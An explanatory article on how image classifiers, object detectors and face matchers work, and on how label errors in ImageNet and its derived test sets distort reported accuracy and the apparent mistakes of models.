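# Why image classifiers still miss objects and faces, and the limits of learned visual recognition

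## How a vision system turns an image into a label, a box or a match

Visual recognition is the branch of computer vision that deals with naming, locating and comparing things in images. Phones use it to sort photographs, and police forces use it to search for faces. Almost all current systems learn from examples. Engineers give a program many images with known answers and adjust it until its outputs mostly match those answers.

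Such systems can mislabel ordinary things. Digital Camera World's October 2026 article *Ring camera's A.I. is fooled by these very normal types of wildlife* describes a Ring home security camera that labelled a European badger as a skunk. The writer suspects that the training images favoured animals found in American back yards.

Calling a badger a skunk is a mistake of classification, the task of giving an image one category from a fixed list. A system that misses the badger entirely has failed at detection, which means drawing a box around each object or face in a scene and giving each box a score. Face matching takes two faces that a detector has already found and computes whether they are similar enough to count as the same person. One product may do all three tasks, which makes them easy to confuse, but a good result on one is weak evidence about another. *When AI Cameras Invent A Journey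 Nobody Took*, a November 2026 analysis in Eurasia Review, makes this point about surveillance cameras, where following a person from one camera to the next is another task with its own errors.

### From pixels to a category

A digital colour photograph is a grid of points called pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, so a classifier starts from 150,528 numbers, and none is much use on its own. Photographs of the same badger in sun and in shade may share hardly any pixel values.

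Most of the model, called the backbone, turns the pixels into features, a much shorter list of numbers (512 in the small network ResNet-18) that training has made useful for telling categories apart. Early layers respond to edges and blobs of colour, later layers to larger patterns. A final layer, the head, then computes one weighted sum of the features for each category. Nearly all the computation happens in the backbone. For ResNet-50, a larger relative, *StableTTA* (Li, Cheng and Gu, 2026) counts about 4.09 billion arithmetic operations in the backbone and 2 million in the head. With good features, even a simple classifier can be accurate. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% on ImageNet, the standard recognition benchmark, from a simple classifier trained on fixed features, a record for that method.

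The weighted sums are raw scores, which can be any size and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. If zₖ is the raw score for category k, and the list has C categories, then

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_C))

and the classifier's answer is the category with the largest p. People usually read that value as the model's confidence.

Suppose the list holds only skunk, cat and raccoon, and a badger walks past. Raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 would come out as roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. The formula leaves no room for "none of these", because the values have to add up to 1 whatever the image shows. Nor does the overall level of the scores matter, only the gaps between them: 103, 101 and 100 would give exactly the same percentages. (The example is invented, and Ring's software may work differently.)

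### Where the features come from

Convolutional networks dominated image recognition from 2012 until about 2020. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image and records how strongly each spot matches it. The filter's weights are the same everywhere, so the network can detect a pattern in one corner that it learned in another. Pooling layers shrink the resulting grid of scores. *Going Deeper Into Face Detection* (Minaee, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes how stacking these layers produces features that draw on wider and wider areas of the image.

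A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer then applies attention, which updates every patch's vector with a weighted mixture of the others, using weights computed from the patches themselves. Opposite corners of a picture can influence each other from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to connect them. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes the Vision Transformer of 2020 as one of the first attempts to classify images using attention alone.

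Either design can serve as a supervised model, which learns from images with category labels, or as the visual part of a model that learns from text. An image-text model such as CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Training teaches them to produce similar vectors for a photograph and its caption, and dissimilar vectors for mismatched pairs. To classify an image, the user supplies category names, and the model picks the name whose vector is closest to the image's. The user can therefore change the categories without retraining the model. *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025) gives CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet as 76.2% without training on ImageNet's labels. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports 88.3% for a later model tested in the same way.

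A multimodal model feeds image features into a language model, which replies in words. Users can ask it about anything in the picture, so it is far more flexible than a classifier, but it is still less accurate at picking one ImageNet category. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy of 72.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (since superseded), 85.8% for the image-text model SigLIP2 and 91.3% for EVA-02, which they group with the supervised models. They used the original labels, whose errors account for part of the gap, and left out images that show none of the 1,000 categories.

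### From pixels to boxes

A street scene may contain no faces or fifty, so a detector has to produce a variable number of answers. Detectors usually start with far more candidate boxes than they need and discard most of them.

Older systems ran a small classifier at every position in the image and at several sizes. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, save effort by first proposing regions likely to contain something and then classifying each one. The proposal step considers nine template boxes at every location, one for each combination of three sizes and three proportions. Single-stage detectors, such as YOLO and SSD, skip the proposals and predict boxes, categories and scores for the whole image in one pass. Birchfield describes them as faster than two-stage detectors and historically somewhat less accurate, though the gap has narrowed.

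The standard measure of how well a predicted box matches the true box is intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect fit. A box of exactly the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width scores 0.5, a common threshold for counting a box as correct.

The same measure helps remove duplicates. Several neighbouring candidates usually cover the same face, and all of them score well. Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats the process with the boxes that remain. In a small demonstration with two artificial faces, Birchfield got 60 boxes that scored above the threshold for being reported. Suppression at an overlap limit of 0.3 reduced them to two, one centred exactly on a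 face and the other within a couple of pixels of the centre. The rule is crude, because two real people standing close together also produce overlapping boxes, and it can delete one of the correct ones.

The user sees only the detections that score above a threshold someone has chosen. Birchfield ran a ready-made Faster R-CNN on an everyday photograph with the threshold at 0.7, and it returned two cats and two remote controls, all correct. The detector had also found a "couch" and a "bed", each covering most of the picture, but their scores of around 0.54 were too low to be shown. With a lower threshold it would have reported both, though they are unlikely to both be right.

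A false positive is a report of something that is not there. In Birchfield's test, a Viola-Jones face detector, a design from 2001, returned four boxes on a photograph of the three Apollo 11 astronauts. Three boxes marked the faces, and the fourth marked a patch of fabric on Buzz Aldrin's sleeve. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, here three out of four, or 75%. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports, here three out of three, or 100%. YuNet, a newer neural network, found only the three faces, so its precision and recall were both 100%.

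A false negative is a real object that gets no box. False negatives are harder to count than false positives because someone must first decide which objects were there to find. On 22 January 2025, a student shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, and the school's AI gun detection system, Omnilert, raised no alarm. District officials said the shooter was too far from the cameras, Musa reported for CNN. Omnilert's chief executive told Gizmodo that the weapon was not visible and that the system had not failed to recognise it. If the company is right, the images gave the software nothing to detect, so strictly the miss should not count as a false negative when measuring how well the detector works.

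### From two faces to a match

To match faces, a system first detects each face in an image and crops it. It usually rotates and scales the crop so that the eyes fall in standard positions, then passes it through a network that outputs a feature vector. The network is trained to produce more similar vectors for photographs of the same person than for photographs of different people. The system declares a match if the similarity between two vectors exceeds a threshold. It can compare one pair of faces, as when unlocking a phone, or compare a single face with a whole collection.

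Face matching doesn't use a fixed list of people, so an operator can add someone new with one photograph and no retraining. In a false match, the system accepts two different people as one. In a false non-match, it fails to recognise that two images show the same person. A face that the detector missed never reaches the matching stage, which is one reason Minaee and colleagues call detection a crucial first step.

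### Training, and what it assumes

A model learns its filters and attention weights through training rather than having them written by hand. Training typically starts from random weights, runs labelled images through the model and measures the error on each with a loss function. For classifiers this is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the softmax value for the correct category. The loss is about 0.17 if the correct category gets 84% and about 3.2 if it gets 4%. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and the training program shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. It repeats this many thousands of times with fresh batches of images.

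Because training minimizes the average loss, a kind of image that makes up one in ten thousand of the training set has very little effect on the weights, even if the model handles it badly. The loss also depends only on the model's output, so using any cue that predicts the label will lower it, whether or not the cue is sensible.

A low loss on the training images matters little unless the system also does well on new ones. The usual reason to expect this is the assumption that test images are drawn independently from the same source as the training images. If so, accuracy on images held back from training is a fair estimate of accuracy on other images from that source, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the size of the sample. That uncertainty is small. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) gives a range of 82.5% to 83.2% around a score of 82.9%. But the estimate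 applies only to images from the same source, so if a camera's training images came from American gardens, its measured accuracy may not hold for badgers in Britain.

A classifier's accuracy can also depend on which images it processes together. Li and colleagues tested a method that pools information across neighbouring images. They ran it through ImageNet in category order, so that on average 92% of the images in each batch of 16 belonged to one category, and accuracy rose substantially. They present the method as suited to video or bursts of similar photographs, and its scores are not comparable with ordinary ImageNet results, in which each image is classified independently.

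### ImageNet and its scores

Most of what researchers know about classifier accuracy comes from ImageNet. The full collection has more than 14 million hand-annotated images in over 20,000 categories, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025). The name usually refers to a subset used in an annual contest from 2010, which has 1,000 categories, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images (50 per category). *Eval Factsheets* (2025) also lists 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withhold, but published scores are generally for the validation set.

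Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first choice matches the label. The contest also popularized top-5 accuracy, a more forgiving measure that counts an image as correct if the label is among the model's five highest-scoring categories. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the contest's top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. The turning point was 2012, when the convolutional network AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points.

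Top-1 accuracy started much lower and took longer to climb. *MAPS* (2026) lists scores for the versions of older networks that researchers now download, and OpenCodePapers' dated leaderboard, *image classification on imagenet*, covers many of the later networks. Models passed 90% around the time of *CoAtNet* (2021), which combined convolution with attention.

| Date | Model | Top-1 accuracy | Source |
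|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 56.5% | *MAPS* |
| 2015 | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | *MAPS* |
| By February 2019 | PNASNet | 82.9% | *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* |
| June 2019 | FixResNeXt-101 | 86.4% | OpenCodePapers |
| November 2019 | Noisy Student | 88.4% | OpenCodePapers |
| June 2021 | CoAtNet-7 | 90.9% | *CoAtNet* |
| May 2022 | CoCa | 91.0% | OpenCodePapers |
| February 2023 | BASIC-L, trained with the Lion algorithm | 91.1% | Chen and colleagues |

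Accuracy rose by almost 20 points in the first three years. The last step in the table, from 91.0% to 91.1%, is a difference of about 50 validation images. *OmniVec* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2023) reports 92.4%, but no other result matches it, and the leaderboard lists the successor model, OmniVec2, at 89.3%. About 91% is a safer figure for the current best, and it is consistent with the 91.3% that Volkov and colleagues measured for EVA-02 in 2026.

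Much of the later progress came from training on images from outside ImageNet. Li and colleagues point out that scores above 85% often depend on far larger training collections, such as one of 300 million images. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet's training images, about five points below the best score. It is unclear how much of the remaining 9% error comes from model mistakes, because Volkov and colleagues judge about 12% of the validation labels to be wrong.

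## What an ImageNet score measures once its labels are checked

Wrong labels account for only some of the errors that the best classifiers still make on ImageNet, so the models have more to learn from it. A wrong label causes a correct answer to be marked as an error, but it also hides a real error whenever the model repeats the label's mistake.

### Where the wrong labels came from

ImageNet's builders searched the web for pictures of a category and asked people whether each picture contained it. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) explain in *Are we done with ImageNet?* how this method produces wrong or incomplete labels. Someone asked whether a picture of a feather boa shows a "quill" may well say yes, because "feather boa" isn't offered as an alternative. A picture of a desk may show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, yet it gets only one label, typically the search term that found it.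 The category list also contains near-duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" or "laptop" and "notebook", that nobody can tell apart by looking.

Some categories no longer match their names. Volkov and colleagues note that the images under "tiger cat" include striped house cats, oncillas (small wild cats) and tigers.

### Corrections before 2026

Beyer and colleagues gathered candidate categories from six models and had five people judge each candidate. They skipped the images on which all six models agreed with the original label, about half the set. The new labels, called ReaL, allow several categories per image, and a model is right if its first choice is one of them. The original labels scored only 90.0% by that standard, and two models of the time scored about half a point higher.

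Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for outright errors in ImageNet's validation labels. A program flagged 5,440 labels that a classifier's predictions contradicted, and five crowd workers examined each one. For 2,916 images, or 5.8% of the validation set, fewer than three of the five workers thought the labelled category was present. Northcutt and his colleagues treat this as a lower bound because the workers checked only the flagged labels.

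Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed the mistakes of one strong model, a vision transformer with 89.5% top-1 accuracy. On 20,000 images that experts had already given multiple labels, the model still made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five examined each one, in one case identifying the city in the background to establish that a yellow car was a taxi. It decided that 298 of the 676 were correct, unclear or caused by a bad label. One of these was the bagel of the title, an unbaked ring that the benchmark labels "dough". The panel judged about 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes to be major, meaning that anyone who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong, as when the model labeled another picture of dough "jigsaw puzzle".

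Single labels cause a large share of weaker models' apparent errors too. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues sorted the errors of 962 models by type and attributed up to 60% of top-1 errors to objects that the single label leaves out. They also found that severe errors become rarer as top-1 accuracy rises, so the flawed score is still useful for ranking models.

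Reviewing only a model's apparent mistakes can raise its score but never lower it, because nobody rechecks the answers already counted as correct. To find mistakes among those answers, reviewers have to label the images again without starting from a model's errors.

### How the ReImageNet team worked

Volkov and colleagues did this for the whole validation set and released the result, ReImageNet, in August 2026. They trained seven annotators, none of them a professional in wildlife or other specialist categories, and divided the 1,000 categories into 97 related groups. Before labelling a group, an annotator studied its images, looked up distinguishing features and wrote a working definition of each category based on what the images showed. For example, the category "ear, spike, capitulum" officially means a spike of grain, but the images were overwhelmingly of corn. The annotator then drew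 boxes around objects and named them, with the option of using a detector's suggested boxes and an image-text model's top 20 label suggestions, which were shown on screen.

At first the team wanted every visible object labelled, but annotators kept finding objects a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only from context. The number of labels came to depend on how hard each person looked, so the team limited the labels to objects that stand out at first viewing. A second pass, still under way at publication, adds suggestions from multimodal models.

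The team already had evidence that a model could help annotators. In their earlier study of 625 categories, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), annotators rechecked difficult images on which OpenAI's GPT-4o had disagreed with them. In about half the cases, they accepted the model's answer, either instead of their own label or in addition to it. They rejected it in the rest, so careful annotators and the model had both missed a lot.

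ReImageNet finds several valid labels on 33.3% of the images and none on 3.8%. The original label is wrong for 6,036 of the 50,000 images, or 12%. Of these, 2,763 have one valid label that differs from the original, 1,387 have several valid labels that don't include the original, and 1,886 show none of the 1,000 categories.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, uses the same annotations and finds that 5,410 of 48,912 labels, or 11.1%, are wrong. For this count, Guo accepts an original label if a duplicate of its category is among the objects in the image, and excludes about 1,100 images whose annotators were unsure.

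The choice of relabelling matters more than these counting rules. Guo applied similar rules to ReaL and got 15.7%. ReaL and ReImageNet agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. The original label is wrong under both relabellings for 3,008 images, about 6% of the total, and under at least one of them for about 20%. So 6% is a cautious minimum for the share of wrong labels, and 12% is one careful team's judgement. The share of images with several labels is even less certain. Earlier relabellings put it between 11% and 22%, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to the original rule of labelling everything.

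### Scores on the corrected labels

Volkov and colleagues tested ten models on the 48,114 images that contain at least one ImageNet category. The table shows four of them. The last two columns cover only images with a single valid label, split by whether the original label was right. DINOv3 learned its features without labels, and its answers in this test come from the labels of the 11 most similar ImageNet training images.

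| Model | Type | Original labels | Corrected labels | Where the original was right | Where the original was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 46.1% |
| SigLIP2 | Image-text | 85.8% | 88.4% | 93.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv3 | Lookup in training images | 86.5% | 87.7% | 94.1% | 35.9% |
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% | 35.6% |

Some of these gains come from a more lenient test. The original test accepts only one answer for the desk with its monitor, keyboard and mouse, while the new one accepts any of these objects. The new test counts GPT-5.4 as correct on about 2,450 more images overall, and the published figures imply that for at least 620 of them, the original label was right and the model had named something else in the picture.

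How lenient the new test is depends on which object one thinks the model should name. On images with several labels, EVA-02 names some valid object 91% of the time but the largest one only 59% of the time. It scores only slightly higher on images with six or more labels (92.3%) than on images with one (91.5%), probably because crowded scenes are harder to read, which offsets the advantage of having more correct answers. The annotators also marked objects that a person notices immediately. On 323 images with several labels where all such objects belonged to one category, GPT-5.4 named that category 80% of the time and EVA-02 74%, which reverses their usual order, though the sample is small.

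### Why EVA-02 barely gains

Correcting the labels raises EVA-02's score by only 0.05 points because large gains and losses nearly cancel out. Of the 4,150 images that show some ImageNet category but not the one on the original label, EVA-02 correctly named something in about 1,400. The original test counted these answers as errors, and they make up a third of the model's 4,172 apparent errors. Since the total hardly moved, EVA-02 must have lost about as many images as it gained, or more. It lost an image only when its answer matched an original label that the annotators rejected.

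At least a third of EVA-02's apparent errors are therefore faults in the test, and a similar number of its real mistakes had been scored as correct.

Supervised models repeat wrong labels more often than other models do, though any model could repeat one by chance or because the wrong category looks like the right one. On 2,972 images with a rejected label and at least one valid one, EVA-02 repeated the rejected label about 61% of the time, SigLIP2 46% and GPT-4o 38%. These rates can be calculated from the overlap Kisel and colleagues report between each model's correct answers under the old labels and under the new ones.

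EVA-02 reaches 97% where the original label was right and 36% where it was wrong, probably because ImageNet's training and validation labels came from the same process. If people accepted "quill" for feather boas in both sets, a model that learns to label feather boas "quill" lowers its training loss and also scores higher on the validation set, but this is useful only on ImageNet.

Difficulty is also part of the explanation. All ten models score between 29% and 46% on the images with wrong original labels, and many of these images show lookalike species or unusual objects. But difficulty alone shouldn't reverse the ranking of the models. GPT-5.4 trails EVA-02 by 16 points on images whose original labels were right and leads it by more than 10 on images whose labels were wrong.

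A comparison of two versions of DINOv3 supports the same conclusion. Kisel and colleagues tested one that chooses among category names by comparing them with the image, and a much larger one that looks up ImageNet training images. Correcting the labels raised the smaller version's score by 4.1 points and the larger version's by 1.4. On single-label images whose original label was wrong, the smaller version scored 36% and the larger 27%, though the larger was slightly better overall. Neither version learned its visual features from ImageNet's labels, so the larger one probably picked up ImageNet's labeling errors from the training labels it uses in the last step.

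The main objection to this reading is that the annotators saw suggestions from an image-text model in the first pass and from multimodal models in the second. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may have influenced the labels, which would make SigLIP2 and GPT-5.4 look more accurate than they are.

In 2020 Beyer and colleagues calculated how often a model would match the original label if it recognised everything in a picture and named one valid category at random. For "desktop computer", whose images usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, it would match 30% of the time. Noisy Student, a leading supervised model of the time, matched 71% of the time. Part of the gap may reflect reasonable judgements about each picture's main subject, but they found the same pattern across many ambiguous categories. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks were better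 than small ones at reproducing wrong labels and worse at giving the corrected answer.

Part of the supervised models' lead on ImageNet therefore comes from familiarity with the dataset. Correcting the labels shrinks EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 from 18.8 points to 13.7, which is still large.

EVA-02's corrected score depends on which labels are used. Volkov and colleagues also scored it against earlier relabellings, on sets of images where its accuracy with the original labels was always close to 90.7%. It got 84.7% with one set of labels, 91.4% with ReaL and 96.3% with the expert labels that Vasudevan and colleagues had started from, so its remaining error ranges from about 4% to 15%.

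### Toys, drawings and visible text

The ReImageNet annotators also tagged objects with attributes, which show where models struggle even when the label is right. The clearest weakness is with renditions, the team's term for toys, drawings, sculptures and other imitations of real things. Every model did worse on the 410 single-label images of renditions than on single-label images in general. EfficientNetV2, a supervised convolutional network, dropped 9.8 points to 79.0%. DINOv3 dropped 7.3 points, SigLIP2 and EVA-02 4.2 each, and GPT-5.4 2.3.

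The evidence is weak for Volkov and colleagues' suggestion that learning from language helps models generalise to stylised images. A drop of 2.3 points on 410 images is only about nine images, and SigLIP2, which learned from captions, lost exactly as much accuracy as EVA-02. EVA-02 remained the most accurate of the ten models on renditions, at 87.3%.

The models differed more when identifying an object required reading text in the picture. On 284 such images, GPT-5.4 scored 9.5 points above its usual score and SigLIP2 scored 7.4 above, while EfficientNetV2 scored 6.7 below. Crowds of similar objects made most models slightly more accurate, and reflections had small and inconsistent effects. Cropping away an object's surroundings reduced accuracy most for supervised models.

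### Errors in the test sets derived from ImageNet

Researchers have built many harder tests on ImageNet's category list, and those tests also have labelling problems. Nobody has relabelled most of them from scratch, so Volkov and colleagues estimated the errors indirectly. They kept only the images on which GPT-5.4 and a large version of SigLIP2, two models whose mistakes are largely unrelated, gave the same answer. These shared answers are wrong about 5% of the time on ImageNet itself, judged by the corrected labels, but they contradict ImageNet-V2's labels 11% of the time. The team attributes the excess to wrong labels and estimates that at least 436 ImageNet-V2 images are mislabelled.

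| Test set | Contents | Images | Wrong labels, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet | 10,000 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 7,500 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | Art, toys and other renditions | 30,000 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 50,889 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet | Everyday objects in unusual poses | 18,574 | 2.3% |
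| CounterAnimal | Animals on typical and untypical backgrounds | 13,334 | 2.2% |

These figures are minimums only if the two models give the same wrong answer as rarely on the new images as on the old ones. That is doubtful for sketches, or for photographs chosen because a model failed on them. If both models make the same mistake more often on harder images, the method counts some of their errors as label errors.

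### Tests built from images that models fail

ImageNet-A belongs to a popular type of benchmark. When models do too well on a test, researchers publish the images that the models still get wrong as a harder test. But models also fail on images with wrong labels, and improving the models doesn't fix this. Guo measured the size of this problem by making such selections from ImageNet's validation set, where ReImageNet shows which labels are wrong.

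Guo used 103 public classifiers, including 66 supervised models that learned from ImageNet's labels. One ResNet-50 gets about a quarter of the set wrong, and 28% of those images have a wrong label. All 66 supervised models fail on 1,892 images. Of the 1,833 with a clear annotation, 61% have a wrong label, and another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Selecting images that models get wrong is meant to find correctly labelled pictures of a single object on which no model names a category that is present, but only 204 images (11%) fit that description. For 71% of the 1,833, at least one model named something that was in the picture.

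The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f the share of images that survive the selection, and c the share of wrongly labelled images that survive. Then the share of survivors with a wrong label is

θ = πc / f

Here π is 11.1%, f is 3.7% and c is about 21%, which gives 61%. All 66 models fail on roughly one in five wrongly labelled images, compared with one in sixty correctly labelled ones. Each time Guo tightened the selection enough to halve the number of images left, the share of wrong labels among them rose by a factor of about 1.4. The effect can be stronger on new images. On ImageNet-V2, Guo's formula predicted that 46% of the images that all 66 models fail would have wrong labels, but a separate human relabelling found 67%.

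Label errors also affect the benchmark that Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *ImageNet-Hard*. They collected images from ImageNet and several related test sets that CLIP could not classify in any of 324 crops, made at 36 sizes and nine positions. They knew that some would be mislabelled. Reviewers rejected 2,280 images with doubtful labels, and the team removed several hundred more for other reasons, leaving 10,980. The team estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were still faulty.

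Guo's audit suggests that the true figure is much higher. About half of the benchmark comes from ImageNet's validation images, so Guo could look up what ReImageNet's annotators had found in them. The benchmark accepts no correct answer for 32% of these images. One volunteer checked a sample of the other half without seeing any model's output and found wrong labels on 41% of the images that were clear enough to judge.

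Correcting the labels changes the scores less than one might expect, and the size of the change depends on the method. If ReImageNet's categories count as additional correct answers while the old labels stay valid, the best model's accuracy on the ImageNet half rises from 62.5% to 70.5%. If only objects that are in the picture count, and images with no valid category are dropped, it rises from 64.3% to 65.3%. Under this stricter rule, the model loses credit for repeating wrong labels, as EVA-02 does in ReImageNet. The ranking of the 103 models barely changes.

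ImageNet-A's labels were much better. The same volunteer reviewed 200 of its images and found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 that were clear enough to judge, with a margin of error from 5% to 16%. That is no higher than ImageNet's 11.1%. Counting the 60 undecided images, the error rate would be 7% if all their labels were correct and 37% if none were. Two recent multimodal models that Guo used as judges were little help, as they agreed on only one of the 14 labels the volunteer found wrong.

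The difference probably comes from what happened after the images were selected. When Guo applied a version of ImageNet-A's failure rule to ImageNet's validation images, 24% of the selected images had wrong labels, compared with 6.5% for the same categories overall. The rule alone therefore picks out mislabeled images at a higher rate. But ImageNet-A's builders then had people choose clear photographs of single objects, which would have removed many of the mislabeled ones. Taesiri and colleagues also cleaned their collection by hand, so a manual check doesn't guarantee correct labels.

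A low score on a test of this kind is therefore weak evidence that models can't recognise what the images show, unless someone has checked the labels of the remaining images. Guo did this for the 5,735 ImageNet validation images that at least 50 of the 66 supervised models get wrong. According to both ReaL and ReImageNet, 444 of them show only the labelled category. Another 36 models, not used in the selection, averaged 22% accuracy on the full 5,735 images and 44% on the 444 confirmed ones, compared with 79% on the whole validation set.

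## Why classifiers confuse simple categories

A classifier assigns every image one category from its list, even if the image shows two listed objects or none. This rule alone causes some confusion between everyday things. The rest has several causes, only some of which are failures to recognise what is in the picture.

### The forced choice

Suppose a photograph shows a kite in a clear sky, and the classifier can label it "kite", "parachute" or "umbrella". It computes raw scores of 2.0 for kite, 2.3 for parachute and 0.5 for umbrella. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 9.97 and 1.65, which add up to 19.01. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 39%, 52% and 9%, so the classifier labels the photograph "parachute".

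That answer depends on a gap of 0.3 between two scores, and a slightly different camera angle could easily shift either score by that much. If the score for kite rose to 2.4 and the others stayed the same, the probabilities would be about 49%, 44% and 7%, and the classifier would be right. Top-1 accuracy counts the first case as wrong and the second as correct, although the scores are nearly the same.

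A picture that shows objects from several categories causes a different problem. Peychev and colleagues give the example of a photograph labelled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence, both of them ImageNet categories. A model that scores all three equally can give each at most a third of the total score, and its single answer has to leave two of them out.

Sometimes the most prominent thing in a picture doesn't belong to any of the classifier's categories. Vasudevan and colleagues found a photograph labelled "syringe" whose main subject is a chinchilla. ImageNet has no chinchilla category, and the vision transformer they studied predicted "hamster". A person limited to the same categories might well choose the same label.

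### Four sources of confusion

Some categories overlap by definition. A "tusker" is any animal with tusks, so a model that gives this answer for an African elephant is correct, even if the image is labeled "African elephant". Other categories were meant to be different but contain the same kind of picture. WordNet, the dictionary database behind ImageNet's category names, defines "sunglass" as a lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, but the pictures in that category show ordinary sunglasses, which have their own category, "sunglasses". Kisel and colleagues list more pairs that often can't be told apart in a photograph, such as a printer and a photocopier, or the insides of a bookshop and a library.

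Models also make errors because some objects often appear together. Besides naming an object other than the labelled one in a crowded scene, a model may name an absent object because things usually seen with it are present. In one example from Peychev and colleagues, a model labels a picture of a ski mask in front of mountains "ski", though no skis are visible. They count an answer as correct if it matches any object listed for the picture, and attribute up to 15% of the best models' remaining errors on man-made objects to this kind of mistake.

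Confusion between lookalike categories accounts for the largest share of errors. Peychev and colleagues sorted most of ImageNet's categories into 161 groups whose members an untrained person could mix up, such as the French horn and the cornet. Confusion within a group explains up to 88% of a model's remaining errors on living things and up to 50% on man-made objects. Vasudevan and colleagues' expert panel found a similar pattern when it reviewed mistakes by hand. Of the 378 real mistakes it confirmed, 64% were between lookalikes on ImageNet's list. In another 14%, the object, such as a chinchilla, was not on the list and the model chose a similar category. The mistakes were spread across many categories. The most frequently confused pairs, such as American chameleon and green lizard, came up only five times each, and most pairs came up once or twice, so collecting more pictures of a few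 categories would fix little.

The remaining errors are ones that no person would make. For example, the vision transformer labeled a hammer standing upright outdoors as a shovel. Vasudevan and colleagues found that the ten most similar training images all showed shovels standing upright outdoors. No other hammer in the validation images they used stood upright or was outdoors. The model had probably learned the usual setting of a shovel along with its shape.

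The number of such errors depends on how mistakes are classified. The panel assigned a type even to the 155 mistakes it rated as major, and some of those were confusions between lookalikes. Peychev and colleagues' program, which always picks the mildest explanation available, found no explanation for 62 of the 378 mistakes, or 16%. Better models make fewer of the obvious errors. Vasudevan and colleagues made a small test from 68 images on which at least three of four strong models had failed badly. Most older networks, from AlexNet to the ResNets, got between 10 and 25 right, and a version of CoCa with 91.0% top-1 accuracy got 42 right.

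### The D2O test, and what its kites were

The kite mistaken for a parachute comes from *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)*, a test set of 8,060 images in 36 categories that Borji (2023) collected. Twenty-nine of the categories also appear in ImageNet, and Borji used most of the others to test commercial detectors. Borji searched Flickr and Google with terms for countries, materials, decades and oddities such as "odd helmet", and added pictures from image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. Many of the images are drawings or clip art, or show objects made of unusual materials. Most show one main object, and three annotators confirmed every label. Unlike ImageNet-A's builders, Borji did not select images because a model had failed on them.

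Ten classifiers trained on ImageNet averaged about 30% top-1 accuracy and 50% top-5. The best, a convolutional network first trained to predict hashtags on billions of social media pictures, reached about 60%, compared with 85.4% on ImageNet. A Swin transformer that Borji tested separately got 58.2%. The hardest categories were kite, rabbit, squirrel, turtle and mushroom, and the models often mistook kites for parachutes, balloons or umbrellas.

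ImageNet's "kite" category is the bird of prey. A model trained on ImageNet therefore has no category for the toy, and "parachute" is a sensible choice from the categories it has. Borji counted an answer as correct if the D2O name appeared among its words, so a model could only score on a toy kite by labeling it as the bird. The low score for kites is probably a fault in the test.

Borji describes the word-matching rule as generous, and it was for clocks, since "wall clock" counted as correct. It may have been too strict for other objects, because ImageNet has separate categories for hares, terrapins and agarics (a group of mushrooms), and none of those names contains "rabbit", "turtle" or "mushroom". But the models also failed on many drawings and strange objects whose category was on the list, so the gap between D2O and ImageNet can't all be due to scoring.

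Clutter is a separate difficulty. Borji ran the same ten models on ImageNet-A's pictures of 11 D2O categories, and their accuracy averaged about 5%. It rose in every category after Borji cropped the pictures to the object, even though the crops had low resolution.

The D2O scores are now mainly of historical interest. The best of the ten models tested was more than five points behind today's best on ImageNet, and none was an image-text or multimodal model. The closest newer comparison is ReImageNet's set of toys, drawings and sculptures, of which EVA-02 identified 87.3%. Those pictures come from ImageNet and are probably less odd than D2O's, so the improvement on D2O could be smaller than that score suggests.

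### Better on average, worse for some categories

Average accuracy hides large differences between categories. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a ResNet-50 correctly classifies every test image in its best ImageNet category but only 16% in its worst, although the training set has roughly equal numbers of images for each category.

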